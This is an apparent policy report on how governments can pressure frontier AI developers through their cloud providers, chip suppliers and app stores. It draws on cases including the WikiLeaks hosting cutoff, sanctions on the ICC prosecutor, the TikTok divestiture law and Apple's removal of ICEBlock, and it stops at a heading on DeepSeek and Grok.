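# How governments can press AI developers through cloud providers and chipmakers

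## What AI developers buy from cloud providers and chipmakers

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running these models takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres provide. Google owns its data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The hyperscalers use chips from a handful of designers. A government can therefore press a developer directly or through an intermediary, a company the developer depends on for supply or for reaching customers. In June 2026, a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, led the US government to bar Anthropic from offering its newest models to foreign nationals,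 as Fortune reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

### From the chip factory to the user

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but do not make them. They pay manufacturers such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to do that, as staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, explained in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations in parallel, unlike the general-purpose processor in an office computer. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type that engineers first built for computer graphics.

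The hyperscalers design chips too. Google has its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon its Trainium series and Microsoft its Maia. In January 2025, FTC staff wrote that customers could only rent time on these chips in the owner's cloud, not buy them. That has started to change. Broadcom, a chip company, is to supply Anthropic with Google TPU capacity from 2027 to 2031, according to the investment firm InterCapital in *Meet the father of Claude*. Rijo found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) that Anthropic also finances its chip rent through notes with Broadcom. A developer can now deal directly with a chip supplier, which gives a government one more company to press.

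Each kind of chip needs its own software, so developers can't easily switch between them. Programs that rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, run only on Nvidia chips. A developer that loses access to those chips has to adapt its programs before it can use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic uses all three, which must take extra engineering time but makes it less dependent on any single supplier.

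Chips are useful to a developer only inside a data centre, with power, cooling and very fast connections between servers. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes data centres as "giant warehouses of humming servers". Chips constantly exchange results during training. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a large training run therefore needs thousands or tens of thousands of chips in one place. A developer cannot easily assemble such a cluster from spare machines in many buildings.

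Most developers reach these machines through a cloud contract. Cloud computing means access over a network to a shared pool of servers and storage, and customers can change how much they use at short notice. A small firm pays for what it uses, while a frontier developer signs a compute commitment, a contractual promise to buy a set amount of computing capacity over several years. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money however little its customers use its models, while many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. FTC staff examined the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, and found discounts on compute in return for spending promises. They also found that at least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before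 the model was available on its partner's cloud. Anthropic plans to set up data centres of its own, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It could then do part of its work without renting from a cloud provider, though it would still need chips from a supplier.

Training produces a file of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a model's outputs. Some developers publish their weights, and no supplier can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so each answer from Claude or ChatGPT has to be computed on chips that the developer or a cloud provider is running at that moment, a process engineers call inference. Customers lose access to these models if the servers shut down.

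Customers, at the end of the chain, use the developer's models either directly, through its app or its application programming interface (API, a connection through which one program calls another), or by buying access from a cloud provider. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) divides the chain into four layers, from the bottom up: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer depends on those below it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are active in all four. A company that rents servers to a developer may also own shares in it and sell a rival model.

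### Supplying compute and reselling models

A large cloud provider supplies an AI developer with compute and resells the developer's finished model to its own cloud customers. A government can target either service, with quite different effects.

AI developers use the compute they buy partly for research and training and partly to serve users. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Measured by spending, a cloud provider's leverage over Anthropic is therefore mainly over the development of future models. The smaller share matters more in the short run because it keeps the service that customers pay for running.

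Cloud providers resell models from many developers on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI, which Google has renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up*, in *ERP Today*. The same model often appears on several platforms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, went on general sale through Bedrock on September 8, 2026, as AWS announced in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Microsoft held exclusive rights to resell OpenAI's products until April of that year, as Bloomberg reported in *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026).

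Customers buy models through cloud providers partly because they can keep their existing login, security rules and monthly bill. When Amazon began selling OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, it matched OpenAI's own prices and let customers count purchases toward their existing AWS spending commitments (Amazon, 2026). *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) notes that Claude on Google's platform comes with the cloud's existing approvals for government and health-care work. A developer that loses access to a cloud marketplace therefore also loses the provider's sales force and approvals.

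Who runs the model varies by arrangement, even for a single developer. Google's platform provides and manages the servers behind its Claude service. On Bedrock, AWS processes the customer's data inside its own systems. AWS also sells a second version, the Claude Platform on AWS. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles login and billing for this version, while Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary. In Foundry, according to Microsoft, Claude runs on Nvidia chips in Azure and Microsoft bills the customer, but Anthropic operates the inference and is responsible for the quality of service. Microsoft could cut off the Foundry service by refusing customers or by switching off the machines.

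### What stops, and how fast

If a cloud provider decided to stop reselling a developer's models, sales through its platform would end within hours. Requests to those models pass through the same access controls that guard customers' databases and files, so the provider need only withdraw permission or remove the models from its list. The developer would lose sales through that platform but keep its own app, its API and its places on other clouds. Some customers would switch to those, but others could not, because they must keep their data within one provider's systems or have already committed their budget to that provider.

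A cloud provider could stop hosting a developer's model nearly as fast. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's account "highly feasible", because providers control their hardware physically and through software and already use this power widely. Everyone whose requests went to those machines would lose the service, including people who had bought it directly from the developer and had never heard of the cloud provider. A developer with servers at several clouds can limit the disruption by sending traffic to the others, to the extent that they have spare capacity and its model already runs on their chips.

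Training stops as soon as the machines do, though hardly anyone outside the company notices. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so a developer that can retrieve the latest copy doesn't have to start over. The main difficulty is finding another cluster of the same size, which can delay a new model by months. FTC staff cited reports from 2023 that some developers had waited months for servers with AI chips. Large datasets also take time to move between clouds, as Ramzanali observes, and providers charge fees for moving data out.

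A refusal to sell new chips affects a developer slowly. Installed chips keep running, users see no change, and the developer is affected only as planned deliveries fail to arrive. This is still probably the hardest kind of cutoff to escape. A developer can look for another cloud, but most clouds buy from the same few chip designers, and using the hyperscalers' own chips means depending on the hyperscalers.

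Contracts may lengthen all of these times. SpaceX rents computing clusters to Anthropic under an agreement that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. A provider that cut off a paying customer overnight, without a legal order or a breach of terms, would risk a lawsuit.

Suppliers can also slow a customer's access, reduce its capacity or stop a single task without cutting the customer off entirely. A provider that only rents out machines cannot tell which model is running on them without looking at the customer's code or data, as Heim and colleagues noted, so it cannot easily block one model and spare another. A reseller lists each model by name, so a government that objects to a single model could target it more precisely through a marketplace than through a server contract.

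### How pressure passes through a supplier

Indirect pressure involves a state, an intermediary (here, a cloud provider or chipmaker) and a target (the AI developer). The state threatens the intermediary or gives it an order. The intermediary compares what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by complying. If it complies, or seems about to, the developer must yield to the state's demand, find another supplier, or do without. A call from a worried supplier may be enough to change the developer's mind, even if the supplier never cuts anything off.

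A hyperscaler stands to lose a considerable amount if it complies with a government demand to cut off an AI developer. FTC staff found that the partnerships they studied gave the cloud providers significant equity in the developers and a share of certain revenue, so a provider that cut off its partner would damage its own investment. But it could still use the hardware. One provider calculated in internal papers that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Refusing the demand also puts at risk whatever else the company needs from the state, such as government contracts, export licences or merger approval, and these interests extend far beyond AI. A supplier may therefore accept a demand that the developer would fight because it threatens the core of the developer's business.

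The state can apply pressure through four channels. One is a formal order, which rests on a statute and binds whoever receives it. Export controls, for instance, let the US government forbid the supply of certain technology to foreign countries and persons. They also apply within the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"). A supplier that receives a rated order under the US Defense Production Act must fill it before its other customers' orders, so a developer waiting for the same chips or servers has to wait longer. Formal orders generally leave a document that somebody can challenge in court.

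Lawyers call it jawboning when officials press a private company to act against someone else without a formal legal order. The threat may come in a phone call, a public remark or a letter that mentions an investigation. This is quick and easy for officials, and it can get them things they have no legal power to demand. The developer may learn only that its supplier has changed its mind, and without knowing why, it has little to bring to court.

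The state is also a very large customer, and it can attach conditions to its purchases. A US agency can issue a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems. The government can then exclude those products from the work the finding covers. Officials would go much further if they imposed a secondary boycott, forbidding contractors to do any business with the supplier, even business unrelated to the state. A hyperscaler that sells to the government and rents servers to the banned developer would then have to give up one of these customers.

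A supplier can also give the state information about a developer without cutting off anything it sells, and the state can then act on the developer directly. Heim and colleagues concluded that even a cloud provider that only rents out computing power could probably use billing records and basic data on how its hardware is running to tell a large training run from the serving of users, and to estimate how much computation each consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell what material went into the training or which safety tests the developer had run. Providers with closer partnerships know more. The agreements that FTC staff examined gave cloud providers data on model performance, finances and future infrastructure needs, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions.

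A supplier must hand over some of this information if it receives a warrant or if a law requires reports. It can also volunteer what it knows, and a reseller can test a model for weaknesses much as any other customer can. A company that volunteers information may have mixed motives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI models, so an official who acts on a report from one of them about a developer may be relying on a competitor's word.

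## Web hosts and cloud accounts cut off, 2010 to 2025

Cloud providers cut off several prominent customers between 2010 and 2025, none of them an AI developer. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks a day after a senator's staff questioned the company about it. A prosecutor and an Indian oil refiner lost access to Microsoft's services because of sanctions. In two other cases, the provider enforced its own terms of service, and no government is known to have demanded it.

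### Informal pressure: WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, began releasing a large set of US diplomatic cables in late November 2010. When attackers flooded the site with traffic, it moved to Amazon's servers, which could absorb the attack. On November 30, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, questioned Amazon about hosting the site. They also called on other hosting companies to boycott WikiLeaks, according to the Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. Amazon stopped hosting the site the next day, with no public warning. WikiLeaks was offline for some hours, then returned to a host in Sweden.

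A senator has no legal power to order a website offline, and Amazon denied that it had yielded to one. In a statement quoted in AFP's *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010), the company called reports that a government inquiry had prompted the decision "inaccurate". It said the attacks were not the reason either, because it had fended them off. According to Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), the company said WikiLeaks had broken the terms of service, chiefly by publishing material that WikiLeaks had no rights to. WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying, and Lieberman claimed responsibility for the decision.

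The timing supports Lieberman's version, but no court examined what his staff told Amazon. Both versions may be partly true. AWS pointed out that it does not screen customers in advance, so the inquiry may have led it to look at WikiLeaks. Terms as broad as these give a provider a lawful reason to drop almost any controversial customer. A customer who suspects that an official was behind the decision then has to show that the stated reason was not the real one and, under the US Constitution, that the official coerced the provider rather than merely persuading it.

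### Sanctions: a prosecutor, a refinery and a court

Sanctions leave a provider much less choice. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. US companies may not supply a sanctioned person with money, goods or technology. Violators risk a fine and, in criminal cases, up to twenty years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, from the news site Justice Info.

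That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that the prosecutor had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It said it had not stopped or suspended its services to the ICC at any point, but it confirmed that Khan had lost access and did not say who had removed it.

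Microsoft executive Hugh Milward gave British MPs a fuller answer in February 2026, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said the ICC had made the decision to cut Khan off, since every customer switches its own users on and off. When an MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions and that Khan was cut off as a result, Milward answered "We did", then repeated that the choice had been the court's. The two versions could both be true if the court removed Khan's account to keep Microsoft out of legal trouble. Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that Microsoft would leave such decisions to its customers in future.

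The court kept its other Microsoft services, but its staff began backing up evidence in case the company had to withdraw. By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's officials. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar quoted by Justice Info, said that investigations had slowed but not stopped, and that uncertainty about the rules could lead companies to cut off more than the law required.

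The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, on July 18, 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it, according to WorldECR (2025), a journal on export controls and sanctions. Within ten days Microsoft had blocked the staff's email, collaboration tools and cloud data. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* noted that the company had paid for its licences and received no warning. Nayara owns about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, so the interruption caused alarm beyond its shareholders.

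Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court for breach of contract. The court issued notice on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, just before the hearing, so the judges never had to decide whether European sanctions justified the suspension. They closed the case and left Nayara free to return if the trouble recurred. Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reports that Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about "service continuity" for the refiner. Nayara also had to cut output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. An Indian court could not have fixed those problems as quickly as the loss of software.

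In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the ICC for fear of US sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). Three days after that report, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) stated that Microsoft had also stopped working with the court. On October 9 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole court and gave it and its supporters a six-month ultimatum, as Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) describes.

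Thorne had predicted that sanctions on the whole court would "bring things to a halt". The US Treasury softened the sanctions on the day it announced them by issuing a licence that lets US technology companies keep supplying and maintaining business software for the court. The licence has no end date, according to a report in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed in *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026). It does not oblige companies to provide these services, so Microsoft could lawfully decline to serve the court. The Treasury can also revoke the licence, so the court's remaining American suppliers depend on the US government's permission to keep serving it.

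Washington has also used this power against a whole country. In 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle voluntarily stopped taking new Russian business but kept serving existing customers. In June 2024 the Treasury compelled them to go further. Its order covered IT consulting and design, as well as support and cloud services for business-management and industrial-design software. This was narrower than the order to drop every client in Russia that Duffy describes in *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*. It took effect after three months, which was much more notice than Nayara got. Russian companies still struggled, Duffy writes, because every major American provider had to comply and domestic data centres could not meet the demand.

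### The provider's own decision: Parler and an Israeli military unit

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on AWS and moderated its users' posts lightly, mostly after complaints. According to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Amazon had warned Parler several times that some posts violated AWS's acceptable-use policy. On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account at the end of the following day. Parler, which had some 15 million accounts, had less than two days to find another host, and it went offline.

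Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract gave it thirty days to correct a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). The contract let AWS suspend a customer at once for violating the policy, and Parler did not deny that its users had done so. By then Parler had only a bare-bones page, run through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, *Parler loses early legal battle*, 2021). It came back in mid-February with a smaller American host. Parler needed about five weeks to replace ordinary web servers, which many companies rent out, whereas an AI developer would have to find thousands of specialised chips.

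Microsoft took longer to withdraw services from the Israeli military, and the withdrawal had less effect. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, a signals-intelligence unit, was using Azure to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review on August 15. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions of Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith cited Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Employees and investors had also been pressing the company over its work for the Israeli military.

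By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved its data. The archive, which held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, left the Netherlands within days of the article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. CBS News noted that neither Amazon nor the military answered *The Guardian*'s request for comment. Microsoft has not announced that it restored the disabled services, though it said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Because the public review gave the unit nearly six weeks' warning, a provider that wants a cutoff to disrupt a customer has to act before announcing it, as Amazon did with WikiLeaks.

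Smith's letter also shows a limit on what a provider can learn about its customers. Microsoft checked its own financial records, emails and internal documents without opening the ministry's files, and Smith thanked *The Guardian* for information that the company could not have obtained without breaking its privacy commitments. The same limit could apply when a government asks a cloud provider about an AI developer.

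### Which state holds the lever

The state where a provider is incorporated usually has the widest reach over it. US sanctions bind companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, so a US provider has to obey them even if the customer is in The Hague and the server is nearby. Moving data to a local data centre therefore gives a European customer little protection against an American order. Milward told MPs that Microsoft's British infrastructure "is not on wheels". That offers some assurance that the machines will stay in the country, but people in the United States can still disable an account on them remotely.

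The host state, where the data centres and staff are, can search the premises, seize equipment, and fine or prosecute the operators without help from the home state. The Israeli case gave Microsoft reason to take this seriously, because the intercepted calls were stored in the Netherlands. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business, in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), Microsoft found that its Israeli subsidiary's activities exposed it to possible prosecution in Europe. It removed many of the subsidiary's senior executives and moved the office that oversees the subsidiary from Dubai to France.

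A company can fall under several sanctions regimes at once. Microsoft (2023) says that it complies with the sanctions law of every country where it operates. EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in a member state and to any business that a foreign company does wholly or partly in the EU. Nayara was a hard case because the Indian refiner had bought services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, as ThePrint reported, and the parent company was American. Nayara complained that the suspension rested "solely on Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the European rules. The EU could claim jurisdiction over any of the work that passed through Microsoft's European offices or servers, and India could also claim jurisdiction because its courts had authority over the subsidiary.

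ProcoliX was a small Dutch company and, as far as has been reported, was not under any American order. But the US order on the ICC allows the Treasury to sanction foreigners who give material support to people already sanctioned. If ProcoliX were sanctioned, it could lose its bank, its software and its American customers. The threat works because so many businesses depend on something American, and it lets Washington put pressure on providers outside its ordinary jurisdiction.

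Most of the companies most important to frontier AI are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and the three large hyperscalers, so the US government has jurisdiction over both developers and their suppliers. A European government has to rely on what they have inside its borders, chiefly data centres, employees and customers. Congress also used its jurisdiction in a 2024 law that forbids companies to host TikTok in the United States while its Chinese owner controls it.

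### How European governments responded

AWS, Microsoft and Google hold nearly two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure, by Duffy's count, and Khan's loss of his mailbox made that share a political problem. The Dutch parliament had already passed eight motions in March 2025 to reduce reliance on American technology companies, including one calling for a national cloud. Dutch ministers wrote in December that they were talking to the ICC's suppliers to prevent "overcompliance". The court announced in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. Thorne noted that it was still using Microsoft during the change.

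Britain did less. *Public Sector* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) records that when the government was asked in June 2025 how it would stop foreign companies from suddenly withdrawing software from public bodies, it pointed to Microsoft's denial. Milward later offered MPs two remedies: a version of Azure that can run disconnected for a time, and a contractual promise to defend government customers in US courts. The disconnected version covers only certain kinds of work, and a court case could leave a customer whose service is already off waiting for months. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, replied that the US government has "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else".

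The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026. The European Parliament briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) attributes the proposal to Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers for cloud and AI services. The proposed act would define four levels of assurance for cloud services and require public bodies to assess their risks before buying. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) concluded that American providers could not meet the standards for sensitive work because of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that a US provider controls, wherever it is stored. The US law concerns access to data rather than the power to cut off service, but both follow from American ownership.

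The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, called the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act discriminatory and warned that it would fragment the market, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). By contrast, Warso and Irion (2026) argued in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that governments would probably go on buying much as before, because the draft treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security and sets a legal threshold that many public services would not meet. Members of the European Parliament were still pushing to reduce that dependence in November 2026, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), and the act had not become law.

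## Governments and app stores, 2017 to 2026

Apple's App Store and Google's Play Store supply most of the world's smartphone apps. When a store removes an app, often in only one country, people there can no longer download or update it from the store. Copies already on phones usually keep working, and so does the developer's website. Removal therefore does less damage than losing a server, but the two companies can carry it out within hours. Apple has removed apps after pressure from China, Russia and the United States. Requests to remove two AI apps, DeepSeek and Grok, carried no penalty and did not lead to their removal.

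### China, Hong Kong and Russia

On July 29, 2017, Apple told makers of virtual private networks (VPNs) that it was removing their apps from its Chinese store. VPNs help people in China get around internet censorship. China had required VPN developers to hold a government licence since January, according to *Apple removes some VPN services from Chinese app store* (2017). The removals did not affect the services' Mac and Android versions (Morris, 2017, *Apple Has Pulled Anti-Censorship Apps from China’s App Store*).

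Critics asked why Apple had fought the FBI over a locked iPhone in 2016 but would not fight Beijing. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, replied that American law had supported the company in the FBI case, but Chinese law was clear. Wccftech's *Tim Cook Defends Censoring VPN Apps in China* quotes his remarks, in which he added that Apple would obey such a law in the United States too.

That defence was harder to use in Hong Kong two years later. During the 2019 protests, HKmap.live let people mark the positions of police, protesters and blocked roads on a shared map. Apple rejected the app, then approved it after an internal review, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Defends Removal of Hong Kong Mapping App From App Store* (2019). Days later, *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary questioning whether Apple was "thinking clearly". Apple removed the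 app the next evening, as Barrett reported in *Apple Removes Hong Kong Protest Map From App Store* (2019). Apple said it did so because people had used the map to target police officers. Protesters could still see the map because it also had browser and Android versions (Fortune, 2019).

In Russia, Apple and Google took four weeks to comply with an order to block an opposition app. The state censor, Roskomnadzor, issued the order on August 19, 2021. The app, from the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, advised voters on how to defeat the Kremlin's candidates. On September 16, Roskomnadzor threatened both companies with large fines. They removed the app from their Russian stores the next day, as three days of parliamentary voting began.

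Russian officials had also threatened the companies' local staff. They named individual Google employees they would pursue, according to *New York Times* sources cited by Meduza (2021). A source quoted by RFE/RL said Apple's employees had faced "bullying tactics and threats of arrest". The fines and threats came so close together that outsiders cannot separate their effects. But a company can pay a fine or contest it in court, and neither protects an employee from arrest.

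People outside Russia could still download the app, but that did little to help Russian voters who did not already have it. The messaging service Telegram also removed Navalny's voting bot during the election. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said he had followed the two companies because they set the terms for app developers, according to The Moscow Times (2021). Russia's pressure on the two stores had therefore also influenced a company that relied on them to reach its users.

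### The 2024 TikTok law

The United States first tried to ban TikTok in 2020, when President Trump issued an executive order under emergency economic powers to prohibit certain transactions with its Chinese parent, ByteDance. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions because they went beyond those powers. Congress then gave the government a firmer legal basis in the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which became law on April 24, 2024. Lawmakers feared that China could obtain Americans' data from ByteDance or secretly influence what they watched.

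The Act's main prohibitions apply to TikTok's suppliers. An app store may not distribute or update the app for people in the United States, and a hosting company may not supply the storage or computing that keeps it available to them. The text, in the notes to *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, expressly includes cloud hosting. Only the Attorney General can enforce the prohibitions, and the Act rules out enforcement against individual users.

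ByteDance could end the ban through a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled TikTok and that the sale ruled out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the video recommendation algorithm. One test of control is whether owners from a foreign adversary country hold at least 20 percent. The prohibitions were to begin after 270 days, on January 19, 2025. The president could postpone them once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place.

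A supplier that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States, so the maximum comes to:

$5,000 × 170,000,000 = $850 billion

Senator Edward Markey (2025) and two colleagues used this figure in a letter to Trump. Few suppliers could owe this maximum, because the formula counts only users who got access through the supplier's own violation. Apple, for example, would owe nothing for people who used only Android phones. A company that hosted the service for the whole country could come much closer to the full amount.

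Oracle, which hosted most of TikTok's American business, risked penalties of $5,000 per user. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2024) estimated that TikTok paid Oracle between $480 million and $800 million a year. Penalties for 160,000 users, fewer than one in a thousand of TikTok's American users, would have equaled the higher estimate.

The Act also lets the president designate other apps, but only if a foreign adversary controls them and they let users view content that other users created. A Chinese chatbot that shows people only their own conversations would probably fall outside this definition. An American AI developer's app would fall outside it in any case, unless a foreign adversary controlled the company.

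TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that do not depend on what a speaker says. Such a law must advance an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court accepted protecting 170 million people's data as a sufficient reason and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

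The justices also observed, without deciding the question, that the "causal steps" between the law's requirements and the burden on speech might affect whether First Amendment scrutiny applied at all. If a later court adopted this idea, a government could more easily defend a restriction on a speaker's suppliers than one on the speaker.

### Shutdown, reprieve and sale

The threat worked at first. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores as the law took effect, Oracle and the content-delivery company Akamai shut off their servers, and TikTok suspended its service. The service was down for roughly twelve hours, according to *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025). Oracle and Akamai restored it that evening, apparently because Trump's team had informally assured them he would protect them once he took office the next day. AWS also resumed service promptly.

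Apple and Google waited for written assurances before restoring TikTok. On January 20 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and on January 30 the department sent the companies a letter promising to take no action against them. Apple wrote back on February 8 and Google on February 10. Attorney General Pam Bondi replied to both on February 11 in letters published as *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (Bondi, 2025), adding that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for the period up to April 5. TikTok returned to both stores on February 13.

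The extra sentence may well have been decisive. A later attorney general could abandon a promise not to prosecute, but a waiver, if valid, would leave nothing to prosecute. The waiver's validity is doubtful. Legal experts quoted in *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (Allyn, 2025) said that a president's order cannot override an act of Congress. The government has five years to seek penalties, a year longer than Trump's term. Rozenshtein doubted that the companies could defend themselves by citing official advice, because courts seldom accept this from large companies with expert lawyers.

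At least ten companies received such letters, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, and the terms varied. When Trump extended the pause in April, Apple and Google received a new waiver. Oracle, Amazon and Akamai received only a statement that they had not violated the law. Microsoft's letter of April 5 also lacked a waiver, but Bondi sent the company another letter on April 8 that restated an earlier waiver, as the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) shows. Akamai had already warned its investors that it might still be liable.

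Rozenshtein argued that this arrangement gave the White House "enormous leverage" over the companies in unrelated matters. Each day they served TikTok increased the penalty they could face, and their main protection was the president's goodwill. Rozenshtein did not show that Trump had used this leverage, though the companies would have little reason to report it if Trump had. Still, a government can gain more influence over suppliers by suspending a harsh law than by enforcing it, because a supplier that has relied on the suspension can no longer avoid the penalty by starting to obey the law.

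Trump extended the pause repeatedly until a sale closed on January 22, 2026. *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (Schulze, 2026) reported that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 percent of a new American joint venture. Oracle, a supplier that had risked ruinous penalties, thus became a part-owner of the business. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the law's 20 percent threshold.

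Congress got a change of ownership a year late, but it is less certain that the sale made the clean break the law demanded. Senator Edward Markey criticised the secrecy of the deal and asked Congress to investigate. In July 2026 government lawyers concluded that officials could use TikTok on government business again. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the decision because ByteDance still owned nearly a fifth of the venture.

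### ICEBlock

ICEBlock let iPhone users anonymously report sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. On October 2, 2025, the Justice Department demanded that Apple remove the app, and Apple did so the same day. Jawboning, or informal government pressure on companies, usually leaves little public trace, but Attorney General Pam Bondi announced this demand. "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app," she said in a statement quoted by Craw and Dou in *Apple complies with Justice Department demand to remove ICEBlock app*.

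Bondi said the app put agents in danger. Apple similarly cited information from law enforcement about "safety risks", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging* (2025). Its statement began by saying that it had created the App Store to be "a safe and trusted place", the same words it had used about HKmap.live in 2019. A rule about safety is broad enough to cover a map of police locations in either place, so Apple could present each removal as its own decision.

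Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) reported that Google removed similar apps that day for violating its policies and said the Justice Department had not contacted it beforehand. If so, the demand to Apple may have been enough to make Google act, or Google may have decided independently. Reuters described the removal of ICEBlock as a rare case of Apple taking down apps because of a US federal demand. ICEBlock had no Android version, so new users could not get it from another app store. Its developer has since sued over the government's role.

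### Requests to remove DeepSeek and Grok

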